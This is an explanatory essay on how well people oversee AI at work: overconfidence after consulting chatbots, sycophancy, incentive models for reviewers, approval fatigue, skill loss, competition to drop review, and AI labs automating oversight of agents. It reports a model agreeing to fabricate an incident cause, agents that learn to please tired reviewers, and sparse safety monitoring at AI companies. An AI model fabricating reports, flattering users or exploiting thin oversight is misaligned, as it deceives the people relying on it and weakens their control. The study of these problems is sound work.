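Much business advice concerns problems larger than a one- or two-minute puzzle with a single right answer, and people can involve the AI in them in many ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which brand a company should back and to write a memo to its chief executive. They all had the same tool and instructions.

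About 60 percent of the consultants worked with the model on every part of the task, questioning its output and asking for changes. Another 27 percent gave it whole sections of the work and accepted the results with few edits. The other 14 percent used it for selected jobs, such as learning about an unfamiliar industry, and did the main analysis themselves. This last group was the most accurate, but because the consultants chose their own way of working, it may simply have contained better analysts.

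Some of the consultants who worked closely with the model asked it to check its own answer, then accepted a confident justification of a wrong answer. Errors in a model's answer and in its check of that answer are likely to be highly correlated, so the check is much less useful than a colleague's opinion or a comparison with the original data.

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised trial, run in December 2024, that compared two kinds of AI help. The 976 participants, managers in the United States and Britain recruited online, each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years, then revised it. One group revised alone, another could consult GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window, and a third used Aristotle, a system built on the same model. Aristotle uses specialised agents to help users set out a theory of why their business would succeed.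 Two experts scored the plans from one to five without knowing which group had produced them.

Plans revised with plain GPT-4o improved by about a quarter of a point more than plans revised without AI. Using Aristotle brought no extra improvement, but the managers who used it raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points more than the group without AI. They were already optimistic, having given their first drafts an average 63 percent chance of success.

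Results for some groups of users differed from the average. Aristotle raised the quality score by 0.42 points among managers with at least ten years' experience. It raised estimates of success by 8.4 points among managers with doctorates, without a significant gain in quality, and 64 percent of them asked it only one question. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes the experienced managers' gains as free of inflated confidence, but its results show that their confidence rose by nearly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Some increase in confidence was reasonable because their plans had improved.

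These subgroup results are best treated as suggestions for further research. Only 184 of the managers had ten years' experience and 113 had doctorates, and the trial made dozens of comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. The trial also used a simplified version of Aristotle, with three of its ten agents. The finding that confidence rose across the whole sample is firmer, and it matches what Shaw and Nave found with puzzles.

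Executives who consulted ChatGPT about a share price also became overconfident. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested about 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast what the price would be a month later. They then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

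The finding about accuracy is weaker than it seems because every forecast concerned the same company. If Nvidia's shares had done better, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The finding about the change in optimism is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the shares performed. That change is also a reason to keep some discussions between colleagues, who may raise doubts that are missing from a chatbot's answers.

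### Flattery and narrowed options

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, including when the user is wrong. Suppose the grocer types, "I expect to sell 100 crates. Does that sound right?" A sycophantic model tends to confirm the figure, so its forecast contains her error. In the formula, sycophancy raises ρ. The agreement makes her more confident, but she has learned almost nothing. She could avoid this by asking for the model's forecast before mentioning her own.

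Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested four models from 2025 with three flawed instructions from management. The first defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the target and planned around it. The second required a company to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. Claude and Gemini objected outright, GPT-5.1 noted the problem and adjusted the goals to make them workable, and DeepSeek went ahead. The third told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. Only DeepSeek complied, and it proposed firing the whole night shift.

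Twelve answers are too few to rank the models, and newer versions may behave differently. Accepting a low target isn't always flattery, since a human consultant might also assume that the client had reasons for it. But three of the models refused to help with a lie, and only one questioned a silly target. That is worrying for ordinary business use, because managers probably set silly targets far more often than they ask for fabricated reports.

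AI can also narrow the options a person considers. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites Boussioux and colleagues, who found that working with AI made people's solutions to a creative problem better but not more original. A lack of originality can hurt a business plan, especially if competitors are asking similar models for ideas. The weighting formula doesn't solve this problem, because it only combines forecasts about options that somebody has already listed.

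Candelon and colleagues looked for consultants who let the model choose what to do but decided for themselves how to do it, and found none. This suggests that people find it hard to give up only part of their control over the options. A manager who wants to keep control could write down her own options before opening the chat window, for the same reason that the grocer should write down her own forecast.

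### Being seen to rely on AI

People sometimes reject good advice because of how accepting it would look. Almog ran an online experiment in which 220 Americans identified the objects in 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear the result. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

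That expectation reduced their use of the AI by 4.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, and their accuracy by 2.7 points. They gave up some of their chance of a bonus to avoid looking dependent to a stranger they would probably never meet again. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities.

Almog expects the effect to be stronger at work, where people care more about what their colleagues think and where tasks reflect more on their intelligence than identifying a blurred bicycle does. This seems likely in a firm where using AI looks lazy. Where management promotes AI, employees might instead accept too much of its advice to avoid seeming old-fashioned, and Almog acknowledges that image concerns could either reduce or increase reliance on AI. Employees may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame if the decision goes wrong.

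The child-protection workers may have escaped this problem. Their managers encouraged them to consult the algorithm openly in team meetings, and Almog suggests that this removed some of the stigma. A firm that publishes each employee's acceptance rate could easily add to the stigma, and would then find it harder to tell whether employees overrode the algorithm because of private information or embarrassment.

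## Why human review weakens as AI improves

Checking an AI system's work takes effort, which is useful only when there is a mistake to find. As the system improves, mistakes become rarer, so careful checking becomes less worthwhile for the reviewer. She may then check less, and the firm can end up with more undetected mistakes than it had with the worse system.

### The reviewer's incentive

A supermarket chain uses an AI system to match suppliers' invoices to deliveries, and a clerk reviews each match before the chain pays. The system gets a fraction ε of the invoices wrong. The clerk chooses an effort e between 0 (approving without looking) and 1 (a thorough check), and she catches each error with probability e. The chain pays her a bonus b for each error she catches. Checking takes time and is tedious, which is as bad for her as losing ke²/2 in pay, so each extra bit of effort is more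 of a burden than the last.

Her average gain from an invoice is

εeb − ke²/2.

The marginal benefit of effort is εb and its marginal cost is ke, so the reviewer increases her effort until the two are equal, at e = εb/k, capped at 1. Halving the AI's error rate therefore lowers her effort exactly as much as halving her bonus would.

An error gets past her on a share ε(1 − e) of invoices. The table sets b at $8 and k at $1.

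| AI's error rate | Clerk's effort with an $8 bonus | Invoices with uncaught errors | Bonus needed to keep effort at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2% | $8 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 3% | $16 |
| 2.5% | 0.2 | 2% | $32 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.9% | $80 |

If the chain replaces a system that errs 10 percent of the time with one that errs 5 percent of the time, uncaught errors rise by half. Payments become more accurate than before only if the error rate falls below 2.5 percent. At 1 percent they are much more accurate, although the clerk then contributes almost nothing. Problems arise in the middle range, where the system is accurate enough that checking seems pointless but is still needed.

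Even there, the extra errors aren't always a loss. Going from 10 to 5 percent saves the clerk effort worth 24 cents per invoice and lets through one more error per hundred invoices. Together, the chain and the clerk are better off if an uncaught error costs the chain less than $24, and worse off if it costs more. The danger is greatest when the reviewer's reward is small compared with the harm an error does, which is probably the usual situation.

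The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of dismissal, which might keep the clerk alert. But an experiment by Dell'Acqua suggests that they don't always. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with a better AI system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters with a worse system, which was right 75 percent of the time, stayed more critical and improved with practice.

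### The contracting paradox

Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They consider AI whose failures are rare, unpredictable and costly. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, the business school where both work, a firm may then delay adopting advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may do any of these even when a person and the better AI together would produce the best results, because keeping the person attentive costs too much.

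The cost of maintaining the clerk's effort depends on what the chain pays her for. When the AI errs on 1 percent of invoices, the chain must offer her $80 for each error she catches to keep her effort at 0.8. She catches so few that the bonuses average only 64 cents per invoice, the same as at a 10 percent error rate. If the chain instead rewards her for every invoice that ends up correct, it needs the same $80 reward to get the same effort, but it pays that reward on nearly every invoice, including those the AI got right without her. The average cost is then about $80 per invoice, up from about $8 when the AI erred 10 percent of the time.

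Paying per catch also has problems, although it looks much better. The chain must confirm that each catch is genuine, because an $80 bonus gives the clerk a good reason to dispute correct invoices. She would earn one bonus per 125 invoices on average, so her income would depend on luck. And if an uncaught error costs the chain only $50, paying $80 to prevent it makes no sense.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result about paying for accuracy. They assume that the firm can't observe effort, that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome and achieves less than the last, and that reviewers maximise their own expected payoff. If reviewers don't mind risk and their pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the AI's error rate. Bonuses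 for reaching an accuracy target, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers also need payments that grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

For reviewers who don't mind risk, the general result is that payments must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. "Collapse" overstates this, because when the error rate falls tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 percent, the lower bound rises only by half. Paying for accuracy can't work indefinitely, but the theorem doesn't rule out a clever scheme that would cost far less than a flat reward for each correct output.

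In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) attribute the problem to mistaken beliefs about the AI. In their model, workers divide limited effort among projects. If they judge the AI accurately, a better system raises total output because they spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better system produces worse results. In the invoice example, a clerk who believes the error rate is 2.5 percent when it is 5 percent chooses an effort of 0.2 and lets through errors on 4 percent of invoices, compared with 3 percent if the clerk knew the true rate.

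Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, or charging workers part of its cost so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Correcting beliefs is more practical for the clerk, who did not choose the system and can't decide how many invoices arrive. This requires measuring the AI's error rate, because workers' impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial that Qi and Wang cite, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time.

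### More work than people can check

A clerk who wanted to check everything would still run out of time. If 300 invoices arrive in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. If a thorough check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48, and a bonus would not give her time for the other 252.

AI agents make this worse because there is more to review than the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent generates plans, reasoning, tool choices and messages between parts of the software faster than anyone can read them. The reviewer is often also the user, who wants the job finished. Agents repeatedly ask her for permission to continue, and she develops approval fatigue, gradually ceasing to read what she approves. Some users turn the requests off, as many experienced users of Claude Code did. Others take shortcuts. Programmers,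 for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals may teach an agent to produce whatever tired reviewers accept. Their position paper draws on other people's studies. It makes a good case that approval fatigue exists, but doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss because of it.

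Checking also becomes a larger share of the total cost when everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a lawyer charges a supermarket chain $200 to draft a supplier contract and a colleague charges $100 to check it. If AI drafts the contract for $1, checking goes from a third of the total cost to 99 percent. The $300 that used to buy one checked contract now buys almost three, or 300 unchecked ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. Firms can safely hand over work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues are most worried about work that is cheap to automate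 but too expensive to check, where a firm may find it profitable to skip the check.

The gap is unlikely to widen equally for all kinds of work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that programs can test software and quickly reveal many errors, whereas a qualified person has to assess a legal document. The theory of Catalini and colleagues therefore applies best to work like the contract, where a mistake may stay hidden for years and only an expert would notice it sooner.

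### Loss of skill

A bonus can restore a reviewer's effort within days, but if she has forgotten how to do the work, she may miss errors however hard she looks. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues review studies that report similar losses among users of AI, including weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormal cases.

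*The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a simple model of this loss, based on work by Singh and colleagues. Staff work a share h of cases themselves. Their skill fades at a rate γ on the cases they leave to the AI and grows at a rate φ on those they work, but they learn only from cases in which the AI fails. Their skill stays constant when

h = γ/(φε + γ).

If φ is ten times γ and the AI's error rate is 10 percent, staff must handle half of all cases themselves to keep their skill. At an error rate of 1 percent, they must handle 91 percent, which defeats much of the purpose of having the AI. *The Institutional Window* reaches a similar figure for radiology, where radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the machine.

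The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* shows that the required share still rises as the AI improves unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But if checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the share in the example above rises only from 15 to 17 percent. A radiologist presumably learns something from reading a healthy scan carefully, so the model is stronger evidence that people need practice than that they need to practice on nine cases in ten.

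Training new reviewers may be harder than keeping experienced ones skilled. Catalini and colleagues point out that people become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the people it will later need as reviewers. They call this the "missing junior loop". Its effects would take years to appear, and a firm that looked only at its current experts' performance could miss them.

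### Evidence from workplaces

The most detailed field experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), studied 647 customer service workers in August 2024 at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standardised enquiries, while they handled all other enquiries themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

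Standardised chats became 16.8 percent shorter on average, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers weren't significantly more likely to return with the same problem, so the agent and its supervisors apparently solved about as many problems as before.

A monitoring algorithm called in the worker when the AI agent could not solve a problem or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before the algorithm called them. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar chats that people had handled alone.

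| How the worker became involved | Share of the agent's chats | Change in duration | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | Not significant |
| Algorithm flagged the customer's frustration | 9% | 41% longer | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 |
| Worker did not take over | 35% | 65% shorter | −0.86 |

Review worked well for technical problems, though it took extra time. It worked badly once the customer was frustrated. In those chats workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to investigate or solve the problem, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation because the algorithm tended to flag frustration late.

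Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid for standardised chats by volume alone, while pay for other chats also depended on quality, and ratings for those rose by 0.09 points. Pay can't be the whole explanation, since workers put more effort into technical problems on the same terms. Some of the 0.93-point fall may reflect differences between customers. Alibaba assigned the AI agent at random, but customers' frustration wasn't random, and people who get angry with an AI agent may be harder to please in ways that matching can't capture. The experiment shows that a person with full power to take over a case may still put little effort into it, but it doesn't test the reviewer model directly because it didn't vary the agent's accuracy.

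Calling an AI an employee rather than a tool may also affect how carefully people check its work, but the evidence for this is weaker than some summaries suggest. Wiles and colleagues gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an AI employee called Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports 813 reliable responses and no significant differences between the groups overall.

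The difference appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23 percent of the sample. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that, in this subgroup, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool reduced error detection by about 16 percent. These managers were also more likely to ask somebody else to check the work. BCG, whose researchers worked on the study, gives a figure of 18 percent in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and doesn't mention the subgroup. If 23 percent of the reliable responses came from such organisations, the finding rests on fewer than 190 people across three groups, and researchers should repeat the experiment before firms rely on it.

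In the same experiment, 98 percent of managers in the control group asked for a further review by a superior when it was free, but only 45 percent did when they learned that it would be costly.

### Ways to strengthen review

**Reviewing a sample** solves the problem of volume. A clerk who checks 48 of the day's 300 invoices has time to check each one properly, and over time the chain learns how often the AI is wrong. But she can't catch errors in the other 252, so sampling is better for measuring the AI's error rate than for correcting its errors.

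Sampling is also a poor way to find out whether the clerk is careful, because when the AI is good, careful and careless reviewers produce almost the same results. Suppose the AI errs 1 percent of the time and a supervisor rechecks 100 invoices that the clerk has approved or corrected. The supervisor will find no mistakes 82 percent of the time if the clerk's effort is 0.8, and 40 percent of the time if it is 0.08. Random spot checks therefore don't make accuracy pay work.

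**Planting known errors** distinguishes the careful clerk from the careless one much faster. Given 20 invoices with planted errors, the careful clerk would catch about 16 and the careless one would catch one or two. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a fixed share of cases and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. Effort then depends on the share of planted errors instead of the AI's error rate. If the chain plants errors in 10 percent of invoices and keeps the bonus at $8, the clerk's effort stays at 0.8 however good the AI becomes. With an AI error rate of 1 percent, 0.2 percent of ordinary invoices would have an uncaught error, compared with 0.9 percent without planting. The bonuses would again average 64 cents per invoice, but the clerk would earn many small ones instead of a rare $80, and the chain would know in advance which catches were genuine.

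The scheme fails if the clerk can tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest creating the errors by altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may look artificial. Past mistakes are realistic, but a firm with a good system has fewer of them, and a newer model may fail in different ways. Before paying suppliers, the chain would also have to remove any planted errors that the clerk missed. The method probably works better for invoices and data labelling, where each case has a right answer, than for advice on strategy.

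**Paying for effort directly** would be cheaper if the chain could observe effort. An effort of 0.8 costs the clerk only 32 cents per invoice, half of what the bonuses cost. Software can record how long a document was open or how many messages a worker sent, but neither is the same as attention. A firm that paid by such measures would probably get longer reviews, but not necessarily better ones. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, small rewards and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers, but the chatbot was wrong often enough for people to learn from the feedback. A clerk whose AI errs on one invoice in a hundred would seldom get that feedback.

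**Sending only uncertain cases to people** concentrates the errors, so each check is more worthwhile. Suppose a filter picks out 10 percent of invoices and these contain 80 percent of the AI's mistakes. If 1 percent of all invoices contain errors, 8 percent of those the clerk sees now do. With the same $8 bonus, her effort rises from 0.08 to 0.64. Uncaught errors fall from 0.9 to about 0.5 percent of all invoices, even though she reads only a tenth as many. Wharton's summary of the contracting paradox similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

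When people review only the cases a filter flags, their review depends on how well the filter chooses. Reid and colleagues warn that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so a model's stated confidence may not be a good enough guide to which cases need review. Taobao's algorithm was useful for technical problems but usually detected frustration too late. A firm that reviews only flagged cases also won't learn what the filter misses unless it checks a random sample of the rest.

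A second AI system could serve as the filter. But if it silently corrects half the errors of a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the clerk sees an error rate of 5 percent, relaxes, and lets through more errors than before. If it instead passes suspicious invoices to her, she has more reason to look carefully. Catalini and colleagues add that AI checking AI can create false confidence, because two systems may miss the same errors.

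The design of the reviewer's job matters as well as the pay. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to review an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the system's typical weaknesses or deciding borderline cases, and they wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, but the reviewers' preferences are consistent with the case for targeted review.

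Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make reviewers think at important points, rotation between tasks, and training to recognise fatigue. They also want deployers to preserve people's skills at the work. The supermarket chain could have its clerk match some invoices before she sees the AI's answer. This would take longer than approving the AI's matches, but it would keep her in practice and give the chain an independent record to compare with the AI's.

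## Whether competition pushes firms to drop human review

Careful human review takes time and money, so a firm that pays for it may lose business to rivals that don't. Some writers expect this pressure to remove people from most business decisions. A small calculation shows when they would be right, but there is little direct evidence that competition changes how much firms delegate to AI. The best-documented case is that of AI developers, which are unusual firms.

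### The argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding what to invest in, which suppliers to use and how to allocate resources. Firms that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might eventually be unable to compete. Other incentives also favor replacing people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings taxes and regulations that have few equivalents for software. Once people expect AI to take over some kind of work, they have less reason to learn it.

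Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once some firms operate at the speed of AI, others need AI to keep up, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control. Managers can hand control of a firm to AI without intending to, through many small decisions that each save a little time or money.

Both works argue for this mechanism but don't measure it. Their argument also depends on review costing a firm more than it saves. If review prevents losses larger than its cost, a firm that drops it falls behind.

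### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an online lender uses AI to approve small loans. In 1 percent of cases, the AI approves a loan that the borrower can't repay, and each such error does $500 of damage in total. Without review, errors cost an average of $5 per loan. A human reviewer costs $2 per loan and catches 80 percent of the errors, which saves $4, so review produces a net gain of $2 per loan.

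If the lender bears the whole $500 cost of an error, competition favours human review. A lender that reviews loans spends $3 per loan on review and the remaining errors, compared with $5 per loan on errors without review. It can therefore charge less than a lender that skips review and still make more money.

Suppose the lender bears only 40 percent of the damage, or $200, and the borrower bears the other $300 through fees, a damaged credit record and so on. Review still prevents $4 of damage per loan, but it saves the lender only $1.60. Since review costs the lender $2, the lender gains 40 cents per loan by dropping it. The borrower loses $2.40, so the two together are $2 worse off.

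In general, review pays for the firm when

sεcL > r,

where s is the firm's share of the loss, ε is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the total loss from an error and r is the cost of reviewing one decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the lender keeps review only if it bears at least half of the loss.

This formula doesn't include competitors, so a lender with no rivals would also gain 40 cents by dropping review. The basic problem is that others pay for most of the damage. Competition matters because it makes review harder to afford for lenders that want to keep it. A monopolist that cares about its borrowers can accept slightly lower profits, but a lender in a crowded market may not have 40 cents per loan to give up.

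Dropping review is sometimes the right decision. If the AI's error rate falls below 0.5 percent, review prevents less damage than the $2 it costs per loan, and even a lender that bore all the damage should stop. A lender that bears 40 percent of the damage stops once the error rate falls below 1.25 percent. Dropping review is harmful between these two rates, because review still saves more than it costs overall, but not for the lender. A lender's decision to remove its reviewers is therefore not enough to show that competition has made its loans worse.

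The lender can also review only the loans that a filter flags. With a filter as good as the one in the invoice example, the reviewer catches 64 percent of all errors at an average cost of 20 cents per loan. This prevents an average of $3.20 of damage per loan. A lender that bears only 40 percent of the loss saves $1.28 of that, so it would still pay for the review. After the cost of review, the total gain is $3 per loan, compared with $2 when she reviews every loan, so competition here pushes the lender from universal review to a method with a larger total gain.

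The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that dependence is hard to reverse also fits the example. Suppose the lender has dismissed its reviewers and the AI's error rate then doubles to 2 percent. Reviewers as good as the old ones would save the lender $3.20 per loan, so it should hire them. But if the experienced reviewers have gone and new ones catch only 40 percent of errors, they would save just $1.60 per loan, which is less than review costs. The lender therefore carries on without review, although it would have kept its original staff at this error rate.

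### Losing customers to a faster rival

Human review also takes time, and some borrowers won't wait. Rivals matter most here, because impatient borrowers can leave only if another lender is faster.

Suppose two lenders have 100 customers each, and this time each lender bears the full cost of its errors. A loan earns $30 before the costs of errors and review. After those costs, it earns $27 with review and $25 without. If only one lender reviews its loans, ten of its customers switch to the other. The table shows the first lender's profit.

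| | Rival reviews | Rival does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Lender reviews | $2,700 | $2,430 |
| Lender does not review | $2,750 | $2,500 |

The lender earns more by dropping review, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn $2,500 each, when they could have earned $2,700 each by both keeping it. Neither gains customers, because both are equally fast. Review disappears even though it is worth its cost and the lenders pay for every mistake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

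The result depends on how many customers care about speed. If only five would switch, a lender that dropped review while its rival kept it would earn $2,625 instead of $2,700, so both would keep reviewing. Competitive pressure is likely to be strongest where a delay of minutes or hours loses the sale, as in online advertising or instant credit. It should be weaker for decisions that take months anyway, such as choosing a factory site.

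### What keeps review in place

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists three reasons why companies in most industries develop their products responsibly: market incentives, liability law and regulation. It argues that these incentives are weaker for AI companies, and that competition can weaken them further by rewarding speed. All three can also protect human review in the lending example, though each has limits.

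Liability works by raising the lender's share of the loss. A lender that bears 40 percent of the loss drops human review. At 60 percent, review saves the lender $2.40 per loan, so the lender keeps it. But as the table shows, even full liability may not be enough to preserve review if a faster rival can take a tenth of the lender's customers.

Competition gives lenders a reason to keep human review if borrowers can tell which lender is more careful. Review lowers a borrower's expected loss by $2.40 and leaves the lender 40 cents worse off, so any extra charge between those two amounts would benefit both. Some borrowers might also wait a day for a safer loan, which would reduce the number who switch.

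Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully a firm reviews decisions. A lender can advertise that a person checks every loan but give that person only ten seconds for each. Borrowers may learn how brief the checks are only after years of defaults, if at all. The market incentive to review carefully is weaker still when mistakes harm someone other than the customer. An employer buys a hiring system, for example, but much of the harm from its mistakes falls on rejected applicants, who have no say in the choice.

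A law that requires every lender to review its loans removes the advantage of being faster. In the two-lender example, it raises both firms' profits by $200, so they should welcome it. But lenders that bear only 40 percent of the damage would each earn $2,760 if both reviewed and $2,800 if neither did, which would give them a reason to lobby against the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their economic power in this way, so we can't assume that competition will leave the law unchanged.

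Even a law that survives the lobbying may produce poor review. A lender that gains nothing from catching errors will look for the cheapest way to comply, which is probably to have a tired employee approve everything. The law would need to set some standard for the quality of review rather than just count signatures. It could, for example, specify the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

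### A related model of excessive automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents the most complete model of a competitive race to automate. The model is about jobs rather than decision rights, but it shows how firms can all foresee a problem and still make it worse.

In the model, several identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm money but puts someone out of work. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces the revenue of every firm in the industry. The firm that automated the task keeps all the savings but loses only a fraction of the total lost revenue.

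Suppose, using the paper's illustrative values, that a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages from other sources. They would have spent half of the $70 in wages they don't replace on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. If there are seven firms, each loses $5. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

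A firm automates until the next task would cost more to integrate than it gains, which is $70 − $5, or $65. It therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35 percent. In general, the gap is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k,

where ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly integration costs rise. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss itself. As the number of firms grows, the automation rate in this example approaches 70 percent, twice the rate that would maximise their combined profits. Owners and workers both end up worse off than under the agreement.

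Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, which is $30 in this example, would close the gap. Retraining workers or giving them shares in the firm would narrow it. A universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't change how much firms automate, because a firm receives the extra spending whether or not it automates another task. An ordinary tax on profits wouldn't change it either, for a similar reason. Voluntary agreements wouldn't hold, because each firm does better by breaking them.

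These results rest on strong assumptions. The basic model has one industry and one period, wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Relaxing the last two assumptions narrows the gap but usually doesn't close it. The most important assumption is that displaced workers don't fully recover their income. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and competitive firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to be easy to detect. They describe the trap as a vulnerability and don't claim that the economy is already in it.

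The model has little direct bearing on who makes decisions. A lender could dismiss most of its clerks and still have a manager approve every loan, or it could end human approval of individual loans and move the reviewers to other work instead of dismissing them. Lost consumer spending is therefore not a reason to expect less human review.

The logic does carry over to harms that firms share. If one lender's mistakes make people distrust all online lenders, that lender might bear only about a seventh of the reputational damage in a market of seven. Each lender would then spend too little on review, and the problem would get worse as more lenders entered the market. This would add to the harm that borrowers bear.

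### AI companies

Companies that develop AI use it heavily in their own research, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are delegating that work to AI agents. The report is by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and its figures come mostly from what the companies have chosen to publish. It distinguishes between handing over the work itself, the review of that work, and the decision about what to do next.

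Anthropic's AI writes more than 90 percent of the code that the company adds to its software. Between February and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. AI leads a task when agents complete most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results.

Review is quickly being automated too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic and OpenAI review less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity specifically for safety. The researchers who set an agent a task may well check its results, but they are checking whether the work is useful and could easily miss something the agent shouldn't have done along the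 way.

People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating some of these decisions to AI soon, and say the companies expect AI to run the whole research process by 2027 or 2028. The companies have an interest in sounding advanced, but their recent forecasts about AI research have not been obviously too bold.

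The report names competition as one of the causes. It notes that a process can go no faster than its slowest stage. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its AI spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Suppose a task takes ten hours, eight of them spent waiting. Making the AI ten times faster saves less than two hours, while removing the wait saves eight. As the AI improves, people account for a larger share of the remaining delay. Some companies also believe that an early lead could become permanent, so each hour of delay looks like a serious loss to them.

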